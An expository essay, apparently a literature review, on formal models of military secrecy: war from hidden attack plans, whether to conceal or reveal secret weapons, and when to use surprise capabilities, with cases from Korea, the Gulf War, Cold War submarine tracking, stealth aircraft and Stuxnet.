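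In an influential 2007 objection to explaining wars by mutual optimism, Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay argued that two rational states cannot fight merely because both expect to do well. Each would see that the other was willing to fight and conclude that it had underestimated its opponent or overestimated itself. The defender in Lindsey's model cannot draw that conclusion from the attacker's willingness to fight, because in the example four out of seven attackers that fight are weak. A last-minute phone call would not help either, because no attacker that has chosen war would do better by telling the truth.

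It also follows that overestimating an opponent can lead to war, because a defender that does so may put its troops in the wrong place. In the usual bargaining models, such a defender only concedes more than it needs to, and peace follows. A weak attacker has a 45 percent chance of winning against a defender that knows its type, but 50 percent on average against the uncertain defender in the example, which prepares for an indirect attack a third of the time. Commanders often try to create this kind of mistake. Lindsey describes how the British in Egypt in 1940 set up fake tanks and artillery opposite the southern end of the Italian line, surrounded by anti-aircraft guns to keep reconnaissance aircraft away. The Italians planned to defend the south, and a heavily outnumbered British force attacked successfully in the northwest.

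But fear of the opponent makes war more likely only up to a point. If a defender thinks the attacker is likely enough to be strong, it makes the generous offer. So a weak state that wants to fight needs its opponent to be worried enough to spread its forces but not enough to concede.

The value of surprise has a similar effect. Lindsey finds that the probability of war, averaged over a wide range of cases, approaches zero when surprise is worth either almost nothing or an enormous amount. In the worked example, raising $\alpha$ from 0.75 to 0.9 makes surprise worth so little that every attacker discloses. At the other extreme, an attacker has much to gain from surprise, but the defender has so much to lose that it makes concessions to avoid the danger. War is most likely between these extremes. The result for very valuable surprise needs some care, because a strong attacker's chance of beating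 an unprepared defender is $p/\alpha$, which, with $p$ at 0.6, would exceed 100 percent if $\alpha$ fell below 0.6.

Disputes over secret options can also last longer than disputes over strength. If two armies disagree about which is stronger, a few battles should settle the question, and many models predict that they will then make peace. But fighting creates new opportunities, such as a gap in the line or an undefended coast, and each side will know things about them that the other does not. Lindsey argues that war may therefore continue even after both sides agree on the overall balance of forces.

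### Models in which disclosure would restore peace

In two earlier theories, states also hide their strength before a war. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008), two states begin with no secrets and then decide how much to invest in their armed forces before bargaining. Each has an incentive to keep the other guessing about exactly what it has built, even though this creates a risk of war. Governments thus choose to create the secrecy that most bargaining models simply assume.

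*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) starts with China's entry into the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950, China wanted to keep American-led United Nations forces from taking over North Korea. Thomas Schelling, a leading theorist of bargaining, pointed out that an early and conspicuous deployment might have persuaded them to stop. China instead moved more than 300,000 soldiers across the border in secret. They marched along mountain roads and hid during the day, and officers could shoot anyone who moved when an aircraft was overhead. The UN command believed it faced about 70,000 Chinese soldiers and began an offensive on 24 November, which a Chinese counterattack shattered.

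China had a reason to hide its army even if it hoped to avoid war. If it had revealed the army and the Americans had kept advancing, it would have lost the advantage of surprise and exposed its troops to superior air power. Slantchev models this as a choice between two demands. A strong challenger can make a large demand, which shows its strength but gives its opponent reason to arm. Or it can make the same modest demand a weak challenger would make, which gets it a worse settlement but keeps its opponent unprepared if war comes.

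Suppose a strong challenger wins 80 percent of the time against an unprepared opponent and 50 percent against one that has armed, while a weak challenger wins 40 and 35 percent of the time, respectively. The two types are equally likely. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.05, and arming reduces the opponent's by a further 0.10. In equilibrium, weak challengers demand 0.53 of the prize. Strong challengers demand 0.65 three quarters of the time and otherwise demand 0.53 as well. The opponent always accepts a demand of 0.53, but 60 percent of the time it rejects a demand of 0.65, then arms and fights. War therefore occurs 22.5 percent of the time, and a strong challenger gets 0.53 on average whichever demand it makes.

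If the strong challenger could prove its strength without losing anything, it could demand 0.65 and get it every time. The opponent would have no reason to refuse, because arming itself and fighting a challenger it knew to be strong would leave it no better off. Lindsey makes this point about the model in general and reports that credible disclosure also leads to peace in Meirowitz and Sartori's framework.

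The example satisfies the simple condition for silence, since fighting an unprepared opponent would be worth 0.75 to the strong challenger, well above 0.65. But the challenger cannot get that war. In Slantchev's game, fighting begins only if the opponent rejects a demand, and a demand large enough to guarantee rejection would also convince the opponent to arm. Lindsey's attacker can reject an offer and attack without making any demand, and because weak attackers do the same, the attack does not reveal the attacker's type. A large disclosure loss therefore produces war only if the owner can also start the fight while its opponent is still unsure of its strength.

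Lindsey emphasises another difference from the two earlier theories, in which the secret is extra military resources that help their owner whatever the opponent does. A state can build up such resources quietly, reveal them at a good moment and demand better terms. It can't do the same with a plan that depends on the opponent being in the wrong place.

The two models do agree that a more valuable surprise can lead to less deception. In Slantchev's model, the more a strong challenger would gain from facing an unprepared opponent, the less often it feigns weakness, because the opponent becomes nervous and arms on weaker evidence. Slantchev also points out that a state that has encouraged its rival's overconfidence can't treat the rival's bold behaviour as a sign of real strength, so it may miss a warning. He acknowledges that this is a simplified account of 1950. It leaves out domestic politics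 in both countries, and war may already have been unavoidable by November.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Lindsey assumes that an attacker that discloses its secret is sure to get a settlement, although a real defender might study the secret, improve its defences and then refuse to settle. In the worked example, a strong attacker treated this way would get 0.55 from fighting the informed defender, less than the 0.60 it was promised. Dropping the assumption would give attackers even more reason to stay silent, so keeping it makes it harder to show that war can occur. The result would be more vulnerable if the defender had to agree to terms before seeing the secret. A later section examines this arrangement, called conditional disclosure.

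A bigger limitation is that the attacker must reveal everything or nothing. A single number, $\beta$, determines both how strong the attacker is and which attack the defender should expect, so the attacker can't prove its strength without also revealing how it would attack. In the example, a strong attacker wins about 73 percent of its secret wars, which are worth about 0.68 to it after costs. A defender that learned only the 73 percent figure would concede up to 0.78, so the war happens only because the attacker can't prove that figure alone.

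Only the attacker has a secret in the model, but in real conflicts both sides usually do. Britain and Germany, for example, each hid radar-jamming foil from the other. A defender with its own secret plans might refuse a settlement for the same reasons as the attacker. It might also be harder to surprise, or so confident that it never makes a serious offer. The model can't be used to tell which of these effects would matter most. Lindsey justifies giving the defender so much other information, including the exact cost of war, by arguing that this makes the outbreak of war more surprising.

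In the model, the defender cannot spy on the attacker. If it could discover the attacker's type, it could prepare correctly, and the attacker might as well settle. But Lindsey (2016), in *Essays on Information and Conflict*, argues that under broad conditions states often fail both to gather information about their opponents and to disclose their own. If so, better intelligence would not necessarily remove uncertainty as a cause of war.

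Lindsey's and Slantchev's models allow only two outcomes, war or a settlement, while real governments can also impose sanctions, support rebels or launch cyberattacks. Kenkel and Schram (2023), in *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options*, show that when such intermediate options exist, a state that privately expects to do better in a war may be less likely to fight one, or may get a worse settlement. This reverses a standard result. They do not study the disclosure of secrets, but their result is a reason to be cautious about applying a two-outcome model to a dispute with more options.

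### The Gulf War and the Seven Years' War

Lindsey illustrates the theory with two wars. In January 1991 an American-led coalition was preparing to drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. Both governments expected a direct assault to cause about 10,000 American casualties, and Iraqi leaders thought such losses would make the United States negotiate. American planners had therefore turned to a "left hook" through the desert to the west, where they expected 3,000 to 5,000 casualties. Iraq kept its best forces in Kuwait, with more than 80,000 soldiers along the beaches, and lost quickly.

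The United States could have proved that the left hook was feasible. Satellite navigation let its forces cross the empty desert, and more than 80 percent of its receivers were commercial models that Iraqi agents could have bought. Iraq controlled the desert and could have driven a few vehicles across it to test the ground. But if Iraq had moved troops west in response, the manoeuvre would have been much less likely to work, so the Americans hid the plan and tried to mislead Iraq about where they would attack.

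This fits the theory but doesn't show that secrecy caused the war. Lindsey cites no record of American leaders considering whether to reveal the plan in exchange for an Iraqi withdrawal, and Saddam Hussein might have refused to leave anyway. The plan's reliance on surprise also makes the United States look more like a middle attacker than a strong one, and middle attackers fight only when their expected losses are low enough. American leaders may well have judged that they were, since the White House considered the expected casualties acceptable.

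The Seven Years' War is Lindsey's example of war through overestimation. Early in 1756, after some fighting in North America, Britain feared a French invasion across the English Channel. France had no troop transports in its Channel ports and had decided to attack Minorca, a British-held island in the Mediterranean, but it kept up the appearance of preparing to invade Britain. Britain brought 8,000 German soldiers to England and kept an unnecessarily strong fleet in the Channel. It sent only a small squadron to Minorca, and sent it late. Britain declared war when news reached London that the French had landed on Minorca, and France went on to take the island.

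British fears clearly helped the French attack to succeed. They are less clearly a cause of the war, since the two countries were already fighting overseas. The case also fits poorly with one part of the model, in which a defender makes an offer and avoids war if it thinks the attacker is likely enough to be strong. By early April the British Admiralty believed that France would attempt a major landing within a month, yet Lindsey finds no evidence that this belief pushed the government towards concessions. He attributes this to Britain's generally strong position. Another possibility is that ministers never thought concessions could prevent the invasion, in which case a better offer was not a real alternative.

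## Hiding or showing secret weapons in peacetime rivalry

Lindsey's attacker makes a single choice between fighting and settling, but most governments with secret weapons are in a much slower contest. The United States and the Soviet Union prepared to fight each other for more than forty years and never did, so any weapon that either side was saving for a decisive battle between them was never used in one.

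Waiting has a price because secrets age. Suppose the chance of war is 2 percent each year, and in every year without war there is a 10 percent chance that a secret weapon becomes obsolete or the rival discovers it. The chance that war comes while the secret still works is then

$$\frac{0.02}{1 - 0.98 \times 0.90} \approx 0.17$$

War comes in time for the owner to use the secret only about one time in six. If the chance of war were 50 percent a year, as it might be in a severe crisis, war would come in time in 91 percent of cases. The case for hiding a weapon is therefore much weaker in a long peace than on the eve of a war.

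A hidden weapon also deters nobody. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life on earth if the country comes under nuclear attack, but doesn't tell anyone in time. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, point out that this secrecy was unnecessary, since the machine would have worked just as well if everyone had known about it. Many real secret weapons would work less well if revealed. The United States has reportedly developed electronic methods of stopping North Korean missiles before launch, and North Korea could repair the weaknesses these methods exploit if it knew what those weaknesses were. Robert Work, then the American deputy defence secretary, described the Pentagon's policy in 2016 as "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage", but this doesn't settle which weapons to reveal and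 which to conceal.

### Two conditions for showing a secret

Most earlier scholars thought states had little reason to signal capabilities that lose their value when revealed. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that a long peacetime rivalry can make signalling worthwhile. They expect a state to signal a capability more readily if it could be duplicated and if it is unclear whether the opponent could counter it.

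The first condition is what the owner has left if the rival counters the weapon. The owner loses little if it has another way of doing the same job, but it may have no replacement for a unique capability.

The second is about whether the rival will counter the weapon at all. The rival may lack the technology or the money, or its own armed forces may resist the necessary changes. Even if it eventually succeeds, it may take years, and the weapon's owner benefits politically in the meantime.

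Both conditions affect how much the owner loses by showing a secret. Suppose the secret adds 20 percentage points to its owner's chance of winning. If the rival is certain to counter it and the owner has no substitute, the owner loses all 20 points by showing it. If the rival has only an even chance of countering it before a war, and the owner could recover 15 of the 20 points by other means, the expected loss is 2.5 points. A fairly small political gain might then justify showing it.

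Green and Long give the example of CANOPY WING, an electronic warfare programme. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed it in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The programme would have been extremely valuable in a war, but the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily if they had learned of it, so the United States had strong reason to keep it secret.

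In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defence communications after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. The intercepts exposed Moscow's false account of the incident, but they also showed that the Americans were listening. Green and Long suggest that the administration could accept revealing this because the ability to intercept these communications was useful but not unique. New procedures and encryption would also have been expensive for the Soviets, and their air defence forces were slow to adapt and powerful enough to resist change.

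Mahnken adds that showing a weapon gains the owner little if it makes little difference to the rival's view of the military balance, however safe it is to show. He thinks China would find it particularly disruptive to learn of a capability that made its large investment in ballistic missiles obsolete or interfered with its centralised command system.

### American tracking of Soviet missile submarines

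Green and Long's main evidence comes from the Cold War at sea. Navies build ballistic-missile submarines to survive a nuclear attack and retaliate, which they can do only while the enemy doesn't know where they are. Polmar and Moore, in *Cold War Strategic ASW*, call the Soviet ones the greatest naval threat to the United States during the Cold War. (ASW stands for antisubmarine warfare.)

In the 1960s the US Navy became very good at tracking these submarines. American leaders kept this secret because they feared countermeasures, such as quieter submarines. According to Green and Long, a spy ring gave the secret away and the fears proved correct. The United States needed years to recover even part of its tracking ability. John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, led the ring and sold secrets to Moscow from the late 1960s until his arrest in 1985.

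Early Soviet missiles had a short range, so the submarines carrying them had to cross the open ocean. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, Yankee-class submarines began patrolling the Atlantic in 1969 and the Pacific in 1971. Through the mid-1970s, about three were on patrol in the Atlantic and one in the Pacific at any time. They left on a strict schedule, which was one reason the Americans tracked them so effectively, according to IUSSCAA's *Open Source Document That Discusses Soviet Knowledge of SOSUS*. (SOSUS was the American network of listening devices on the seabed.) Their captains could take simple countermeasures, such as hiding beside noisy merchant ships, moving as quietly as possible near the listening devices, and changing course from time to time to check whether anyone was following.

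The Submarine Force Museum's *Cold War Cat and Mouse Part III* says that if war broke out, American submarines following Soviet missile submarines would try to sink them as they released their first missiles. Some proposals called for attacking even earlier, when the Americans heard the missile tubes opening. The American effort suffered a setback in 1972, when the first Delta I submarine went to sea with missiles that could fly 4,210 nautical miles (about 7,800 kilometres). It could threaten American cities while staying much closer to Soviet waters.

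#### What American officials said

*U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security* (Perse, 1986) reviews official American statements from 1970 to 1985 on the security of Soviet nuclear-powered ballistic-missile submarines (SSBNs). Its main sources are congressional hearings, defence secretaries' annual reports, and the arms control statements that the government submitted with its budget. All of these were public, so Soviet analysts could read them.

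Officials rarely said outright that the United States would hunt Soviet missile submarines, but they implied it. They described programmes aimed at the whole Soviet submarine force and acknowledged that American forces couldn't distinguish attack submarines from missile submarines. They also often mentioned Moscow's anxiety about the safety of its missile submarines, and Perse found no case where they added that the United States didn't intend to attack them. The arms control statements of 1980 to 1982 did contain denials, but the one for the 1983 budget year did not.

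In early 1982 Rear Admiral Sumner Shapiro, the director of naval intelligence, said that more of the new Typhoon submarines could stay in home waters instead of coming out into the Atlantic and Pacific, where Western forces could more easily find and destroy them. A Soviet reader would have learned that the US Navy was confident of finding submarines in the open ocean, but not how it found them.

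The signals became much more open in the 1980s. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) describes aggressive exercises in seas close to the Soviet Union, and a strategy that explicitly targeted Soviet missile submarines to put pressure on the Kremlin in a crisis or early in a war. In 1985 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that American submarines would attack these submarines "in the first five minutes of the war". Admiral James Watkins, the Navy's top officer, published a similar threat in January 1986. The Navy kept operational details secret for longer. According to the Submarine Force Museum, it did not release reports of two trailing operations until 2000, and even then it censored them heavily.

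#### What Moscow concluded and did

Perse concluded that a reasonable Soviet analyst would have expected American attacks on the missile submarines throughout the period, and that Watkins's article could not have been a surprise. But he worked from American statements, so this is an inference about Soviet thinking. His colleague Bradford Dismukes noted in a covering memorandum that the Soviets may have expected such attacks anyway, because they would have made them themselves if they could.

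The Soviet response is easier to establish. Analysts at the Center for Naval Analyses, which also employed Perse, studied Soviet military writings and concluded that the Soviet navy would guard its missile submarines in "bastions" close to home. CNA's *Soviet Submarine Plans Hidden in Plain Sight* says this conclusion met resistance because the Pentagon expected the Soviet fleet to spread out and attack shipping. By the early 1980s, American officials were telling Congress that Moscow was assigning new surface ships and attack submarines to defend the bastions.

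It is less clear how much of this was a response to deliberate signalling. The Delta I went to sea in 1972, so its designers must have begun work before most of the statements Perse collected. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1985) attributes the new submarines and deployments to changes in the American nuclear threat and the success of Western antisubmarine warfare. Soviet commanders may also have learned a good deal from the Walker ring, and some of them presumably knew from experience that American submarines could follow theirs.

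The submarines were harder to reach in the bastions, but the response also helped the United States because the ships and submarines protecting them were not attacking convoys in the Atlantic. In a long rivalry, a countermeasure can reduce the value of a capability and still benefit the capability's owner by tying up the rival's forces.

According to its abstract, *Conceal or Reveal?* finds that the history of this contest confirms the theory's predictions. The silence of the 1960s fits because the Soviets had an obvious countermeasure in quieter submarines, and losing the tracking ability set the Americans back by years. The later openness also fits if officials by then believed they had several ways of finding submarines. Perse's sources describe submarines, aircraft and surface ships hunting submarines as a team, which suggests that losing any one method would have done less damage.

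But the Navy may have been blunt in 1986 because it knew that Moscow had already learned many of its secrets, so silence would protect less than it once had. American investigators had uncovered the Walker ring the year before. That discovery cannot explain the hints of the 1970s, which came before it. The case also covers only one rivalry, between two very large powers, so it offers limited evidence about how other states would behave.

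#### The risk that others copy it

In *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), published in *International Security*, Allison and Herzog challenged the theory over the risk that technology spreads, and Green and Long replied. This risk is a particular problem for the first condition, because a capability that its owner could duplicate may be one that other countries could duplicate too. The weapons that seem safest to show may therefore also be the easiest to copy. A public display reaches every government, including some the owner did not intend to impress. Even without technical details, foreign engineers who hear that something works learn that the research is worth funding.

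The theory can account for part of this objection by treating copying as one way an opponent might respond. Few countries could have built a network of ocean sensors and a fleet of quiet submarines after hearing an American admiral boast about them, but a software technique or a cheap drone could spread much faster. Including copying makes the theory harder to apply, though, because the owner must estimate how many other countries might respond, as well as how its main rival might.

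### The staged disclosure of stealth aircraft

A state can also reveal only part of a secret. In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, Holmes (2020) suggests that a government could reveal just enough about an anti-ship missile to convince others that it can hit ships from a certain distance, while keeping the technical data secret.

Mahnken lists many channels for this kind of disclosure, including speeches, parades, air shows and press leaks. Some displays are meant for foreign satellites. China has built realistic mock-ups of American bases in Japan on its missile test ranges, and Iran has attacked a dummy American aircraft carrier. In 2015 Russian television broadcast a drawing of a nuclear torpedo, supposedly by accident, during a report on a meeting between President Putin and his generals.

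His most detailed example is stealth, the American technology for building aircraft that radar can hardly detect. The trade magazine *Aviation Week* reported in June 1975 that the Pentagon was paying for early studies. In August 1980 Defence Secretary Harold Brown announced a new technology that "alters the military balance significantly", but he did not disclose that the government was already building a stealth aircraft for combat use, the F-117. It became operational in October 1983. The Pentagon unveiled it on 10 November 1988, and displayed the larger B-2 bomber twelve days later. For five years the Soviets knew that stealth existed but had no official confirmation that the F-117 was in service.

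Domestic politics explains much of the timing of these disclosures. Brown spoke during an election campaign, partly to deflect criticism of President Carter for cancelling another bomber, and partly because the project would soon need a budget too large to hide. The Reagan administration, which had accused Carter of playing politics with the secret, waited until just after the 1988 election to unveil the F-117. In 1986 the Air Force published the cost of the B-2 programme because members of Congress suspected that the Pentagon was using secrecy to avoid scrutiny.

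The disclosure was nonetheless fairly safe, and American officials had better evidence of this than most governments have when they consider showing a weapon. Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet radar engineer, spied for the United States from 1977 to 1985, and his reports appear to have been particularly useful for judging how quickly the Soviets could respond to stealth. A 1985 intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable to stealth for at least another decade.

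The United States also seems to have used deception to protect the details of its stealth technology. In the early 1980s French intelligence obtained the "Farewell Dossier", which revealed most of what the KGB was collecting on Western technology. Green and Long report that the Americans allegedly used it to tailor false information for Soviet collectors. They think this information probably included enough truth to convince Moscow that stealth was real, but not enough to help defeat it. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. The evidence for the deception is largely the account of one of its architects, who cited only unclassified sources.

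According to Mahnken, the Soviet Union increased its air defence budget by 8 percent a year after the F-117 entered service. American strategists wanted Moscow to spend money on defence that it might otherwise have spent on offensive weapons. The F-117 was still highly effective in the 1991 Gulf War, more than two years after its unveiling, and none was lost in combat until 1999, over Serbia. Revealing the aircraft therefore apparently did little to reduce its effectiveness. Secrecy had also been expensive, adding perhaps 10 to 15 percent to the cost of the B-2. It is much harder to show whether knowing about stealth made Soviet leaders more cautious.

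### Why vague hints are easy to fake

The vaguest disclosure a state can make is to suggest that it has something important and say no more. A rival's engineers learn very little from such a hint, but its analysts also have little reason to believe it, since a weak state could say the same.

Hints about secret weapons may be even less convincing than ordinary boasts. A state that hints at a real secret risks helping its rival guess it. A bluffing state doesn't run this risk, so all else being equal, it has more reason to hint. At the 1955 Aviation Day parade, for example, the Soviet Air Force flew its small fleet of M-4 bombers past in a way that made it look much larger.

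A missile test is harder to fake than a speech or a parade if the other side can follow the flight on its own radar, but even a test can mislead. In 1983 and 1984 the United States ran four tests of an interceptor meant to destroy incoming missiles. Mahnken recounts that officials planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close enough, so that Soviet observers would think it had hit. The first three interceptors missed by too much for the trick to work. For the fourth test, officials abandoned the explosives and illuminated the target, which made it easier for the interceptor's infrared sensors to find. The interceptor hit the target, and officials announced a success.

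Mahnken suggests that if a state has a record of hiding weapons and later revealing them, its rivals may suspect that it has more. Bluffing puts that reputation at risk. The Pentagon ended its deception over missile defence partly because discovery would have undermined the belief in American technological superiority that its other hints depended on.

Hints can also gain credibility from the setting in which officials make them. The officials Perse quoted were often testifying to Congress about expensive programmes, and their statements were compatible over fifteen years. If they had invented all of it to deceive Moscow, they would have had to mislead Congress too. That makes deception harder, but the missile defence tests show that it is still possible.

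A rival may be most willing to believe a hint that confirms what it already fears. Soviet leaders took Reagan's missile defence plans seriously because, according to their ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin, they were convinced that America's "great technical potential" had "scored again". Even a misleading hint can be useful if it leads the rival to spend heavily. Moscow developed the very expensive MiG-25 interceptor and SA-5 missile in response to American programmes for high-altitude, high-speed aircraft, most of which never produced a deployed aircraft. Mahnken doubts that the United States could outspend China in this way, since the Soviet economy was much smaller and technologically weaker than America's.

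### Showing a weapon during a crisis

A long rivalry is likely to include crises, which raise both the chance of war and the value of secrecy. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a 2024 study by Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, uses a formal model of crisis bargaining to identify three situations in which a state might still reveal a weapon.

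The first is called revealing to *substitute*. A state that is much stronger than its rival realises shows a new weapon instead of applying direct military pressure, so that the rival corrects its estimate and backs down. This works only if the gap in strength is large and the rival notices the display. The second is revealing to *reduce risk*. The two sides are about equally strong, but one is gambling, perhaps because its leaders are desperate at home. The other reveals a weapon to make the gamble look worse and gain time for negotiation. The third is revealing to *compensate*. A state whose forces have performed badly in another war shows new weapons so that its rivals don't conclude that it is weak.

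Jensen and colleagues apply the first two mainly to imagined crises over Taiwan and the South China Sea. In a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, the United States might demonstrate a secret technology instead of sending more aircraft carriers. Their example of the third is Russia, which they expected to display more new weapons because of its poor performance in Ukraine. But if NATO governments also expect a weakened Russia to do this, they have reason to discount the displays.

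The three situations depend on the balance of power and the rival's beliefs about it, not on how easily the rival could counter the weapon. The study does warn that a hasty display could give an adversary time to develop countermeasures, but Green and Long's two conditions are still needed to decide which weapon to show. In a Taiwan crisis, for example, a technique that China could block within days would be a poor choice even if every other condition for revealing it held.

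Mahnken is more doubtful about waiting for a crisis to reveal a new weapon. He argues that the weapon is unlikely to override the political reasons that brought two states to the edge of war, and that showing it in peacetime will probably work better. American intelligence followed Soviet reactions to stealth for years, but in a crisis the rival's analysts may have only a few days to notice a display, decide whether it is genuine and persuade their leaders to change course.

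## When to use a secret that use will expose

Using a secret weapon usually reveals it, as happened with Britain's radar-jamming foil. Its owner therefore has to choose an occasion important enough to justify giving up the secret. That choice depends on how often important occasions arise and how long the secret would last unused.

### Saving a surprise for high stakes

Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, pointed out that double agents, broken codes, spies and new weapons all present this problem. During the Second World War, British intelligence controlled German spies in Britain and wrote their reports for them. Every lie risked exposing the agent who told it. In June 1944 the British used their most trusted agents to persuade the Germans that the Normandy landings were a diversion from a main attack at Calais. A lie about a minor matter a year earlier might have exposed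 the same agents for much less benefit.

Axelrod illustrated this with a die game in which each roll represents the stakes on one occasion. A player who stops at the first roll wins 7 dollars on average. Waiting for a 3 or more raises the average to 8.25 dollars, but holding out for a 5 or 6 lowers it to 6 dollars, and a player who insists on a 6 loses 3 dollars on average. These figures fit a game in which each roll costs 3.50 dollars and stopping pays 3 dollars per spot. So it is better to save a surprise for high stakes, but not for the highest imaginable. Axelrod proved that the best policy in his model is always to set a threshold and use the secret on the first occasion when the stakes reach it.

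The stakes here include how much the secret would help on that occasion. A trick involving tanks would help little in a battle fought mainly in the air, however important the battle.

A rival that follows this advice and saves its deceptions for great occasions will behave predictably on small ones. A government that reads such a rival correctly in a dozen minor disputes grows more confident, but those disputes are a poor guide to what the rival will do in a major one. Axelrod warned that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting their opponents when the stakes are large. The sociologist Erving Goffman had suggested that nothing should be trusted when the stakes are high enough, but Axelrod replied that even then a government has to trust something. Axelrod also thought that better observation technology might increase the potential for deception, presumably because a government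 that relies heavily on a good source is easier to fool through it.

### Stealth and persistence

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted this model to attacks on computer networks. The owner has a way into a target's system, perhaps using a zero-day, which is a software flaw unknown to those who could repair it. In each period, say a year, the owner sees the current stakes $s$ and decides whether to use the secret. It doesn't know what future stakes will be, only how likely each level is. Three other numbers matter:

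- *Stealth*, $S$, is the chance that a secret used now will still work in the next period.
- *Persistence*, $P$, is the chance that a secret left unused will still work in the next period.
- The discount factor, $w$, is how much a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain today. If $w$ is 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now.

Let $V$ be the value of having a working secret at the start of a period, before the owner sees the stakes. Using it brings $s$ now and leaves a secret worth $V$ next year with probability $S$, for a total of $s + wSV$. Holding it brings nothing now but preserves it with probability $P$, which is worth $wPV$. The owner should therefore use the secret when

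$$s > wV(P - S)$$

The right side is the future value the owner gives up, on average, by using the secret now. If use doesn't make the secret less likely to survive, the right side is zero and the owner has no reason to wait.

To find $V$, suppose the owner uses the secret whenever the stakes are at least $T$. Let $q$ be the chance of this happening in a given year and $G$ the average stakes when it does. Then

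$$V = q(G + wSV) + (1 - q)wPV$$

and solving for $V$ gives

$$V = \frac{qG}{(1 - wP) + qw(P - S)}$$

Suppose the stakes each year equal the roll of a die, $w$ is 0.9 and $S$ is 0.2. The table gives the value of the secret for each threshold at three levels of persistence.

| Use on a roll of at least | $P = 0.95$ | $P = 0.8$ | $P = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 4.27 |
| 2 | 4.71 | 4.57 | 4.22 |
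| 3 | 5.04 | 4.69 | 3.95 |
| 4 | 5.18 | 4.55 | 3.42 |
| 5 | 4.95 | 3.99 | 2.62 |
| 6 | 3.88 | 2.70 | 1.49 |

With a persistence of 0.95, the best policy is to wait for a 4 or more. This matches the cutoff formula, which gives $0.9 \times 5.18 \times 0.75$, or about 3.5. With a persistence of 0.8, the cutoff is about 2.5, so the owner waits for a 3 or more. With a persistence of 0.4, the cutoff is about 0.8, so the owner strikes at once, whatever the roll. The top row is the same in every column because an owner that uses its secret every year never needs it to survive unused.

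Small mistakes don't matter much in this example. If the secret is very persistent, an owner who strikes on a 3 instead of waiting for a 4 loses less than 3 percent of the secret's value, but one who holds out for a 6 loses a quarter of it.

Greater stealth and greater persistence both make a secret more valuable, but stealth lowers the best threshold for using it, while persistence raises it. Stealth has this effect because an owner that expects to be able to use a secret again has less reason to save it. With persistence fixed at 0.8, raising stealth from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the best threshold from 3 to 2, and raising it to 0.7 lowers the threshold to 1.

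The best time to use a secret also depends on how the stakes are distributed. A criminal who steals credit card numbers faces much the same stakes every day and should use an exploit as soon and as often as possible. But in international politics a few events matter far more than the rest. Axelrod and Iliev represent this by making the six rolls worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With a persistence of 0.8, the owner now waits for a 5 or 6, and even with a persistence of 0.4 it lets a 1 or 2 pass. A country that has suffered no serious cyberattack in years when little was at stake therefore shouldn't conclude that its rivals are unable to launch one.

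### Stuxnet and three other cases

Axelrod and Iliev applied the model to three cyber operations and one case of economic pressure. The best known is Stuxnet, a computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Its designers gave it considerable stealth. It sped the centrifuges up in short bursts that damaged but did not destroy them, hid the change from the control panel, and escaped detection for 17 months. Axelrod and Iliev judge that the stakes were high, because delaying enrichment was worth far more before Iran could build a bomb than afterwards, and that persistence was low, because the worm relied on four zero-days. The stealth, high stakes and low persistence all favoured early use.

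The claim of low persistence is the weakest part of this account. A weapon built from several exploits can fail if any one of them does, but Axelrod and Iliev also report that over three years independent researchers rediscovered only 3 to 5 percent of the flaws found in two web browsers. If Stuxnet's four flaws had been equally hard to rediscover, the chance that nobody found any of them in three years would have been at least 81 percent. Iran might have closed off the attack in other ways, such as by replacing equipment, but the number of exploits alone doesn't show that the attackers were running out of time. High stakes and good stealth would explain the timing without low persistence.

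In 2012 a cyberattack that Axelrod and Iliev attribute to Iran spread to 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco. The company noticed it promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. Attackers normally have reason to wait when their attack is so easy to detect. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that Iran felt it had to respond quickly to Stuxnet to show audiences at home and abroad that it wasn't passive. Mistakes in the program suggest that its programmers were in a hurry.

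Chinese military espionage against American companies is harder to explain. The spies used their methods year after year when the stakes were only moderate, and careful targets often caught them. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that the spies may have expected their methods to go out of date soon, or expected careless targets not to notice. Some victims did take several years to detect the intrusion.

The economic case is the only one in which Axelrod and Iliev think the owner acted too soon. In September 2010, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat, China stopped exporting rare earths, materials that electronics and car makers need. China supplied 97 percent of the world's rare earth exports. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China used a resource that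 was very persistent but had very little stealth, and did so over a fairly minor dispute.

That verdict looks less secure now. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China restricted rare-earth exports again, and car makers soon ran short of magnets. Importing countries were evidently still dependent on China fifteen years after the 2010 cutoff, so the resource kept its value after its first use better than Axelrod and Iliev expected. It also wasn't much of a secret, since anyone could look up China's share of the market. The 2010 cutoff revealed China's willingness to exploit that share.

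These cases illustrate the model but don't test it. Nobody measured the stakes, stealth or persistence beforehand, and high stakes, high stealth or low persistence can each justify early use, so an analyst can explain almost any early attack after the fact. Maheux (2014), in *Assessing the Intentions and Timing of Malware*, extended the exercise to eight malware samples, also from past attacks, and sorted them into four classes by persistence and stealth.

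### An opponent who adapts

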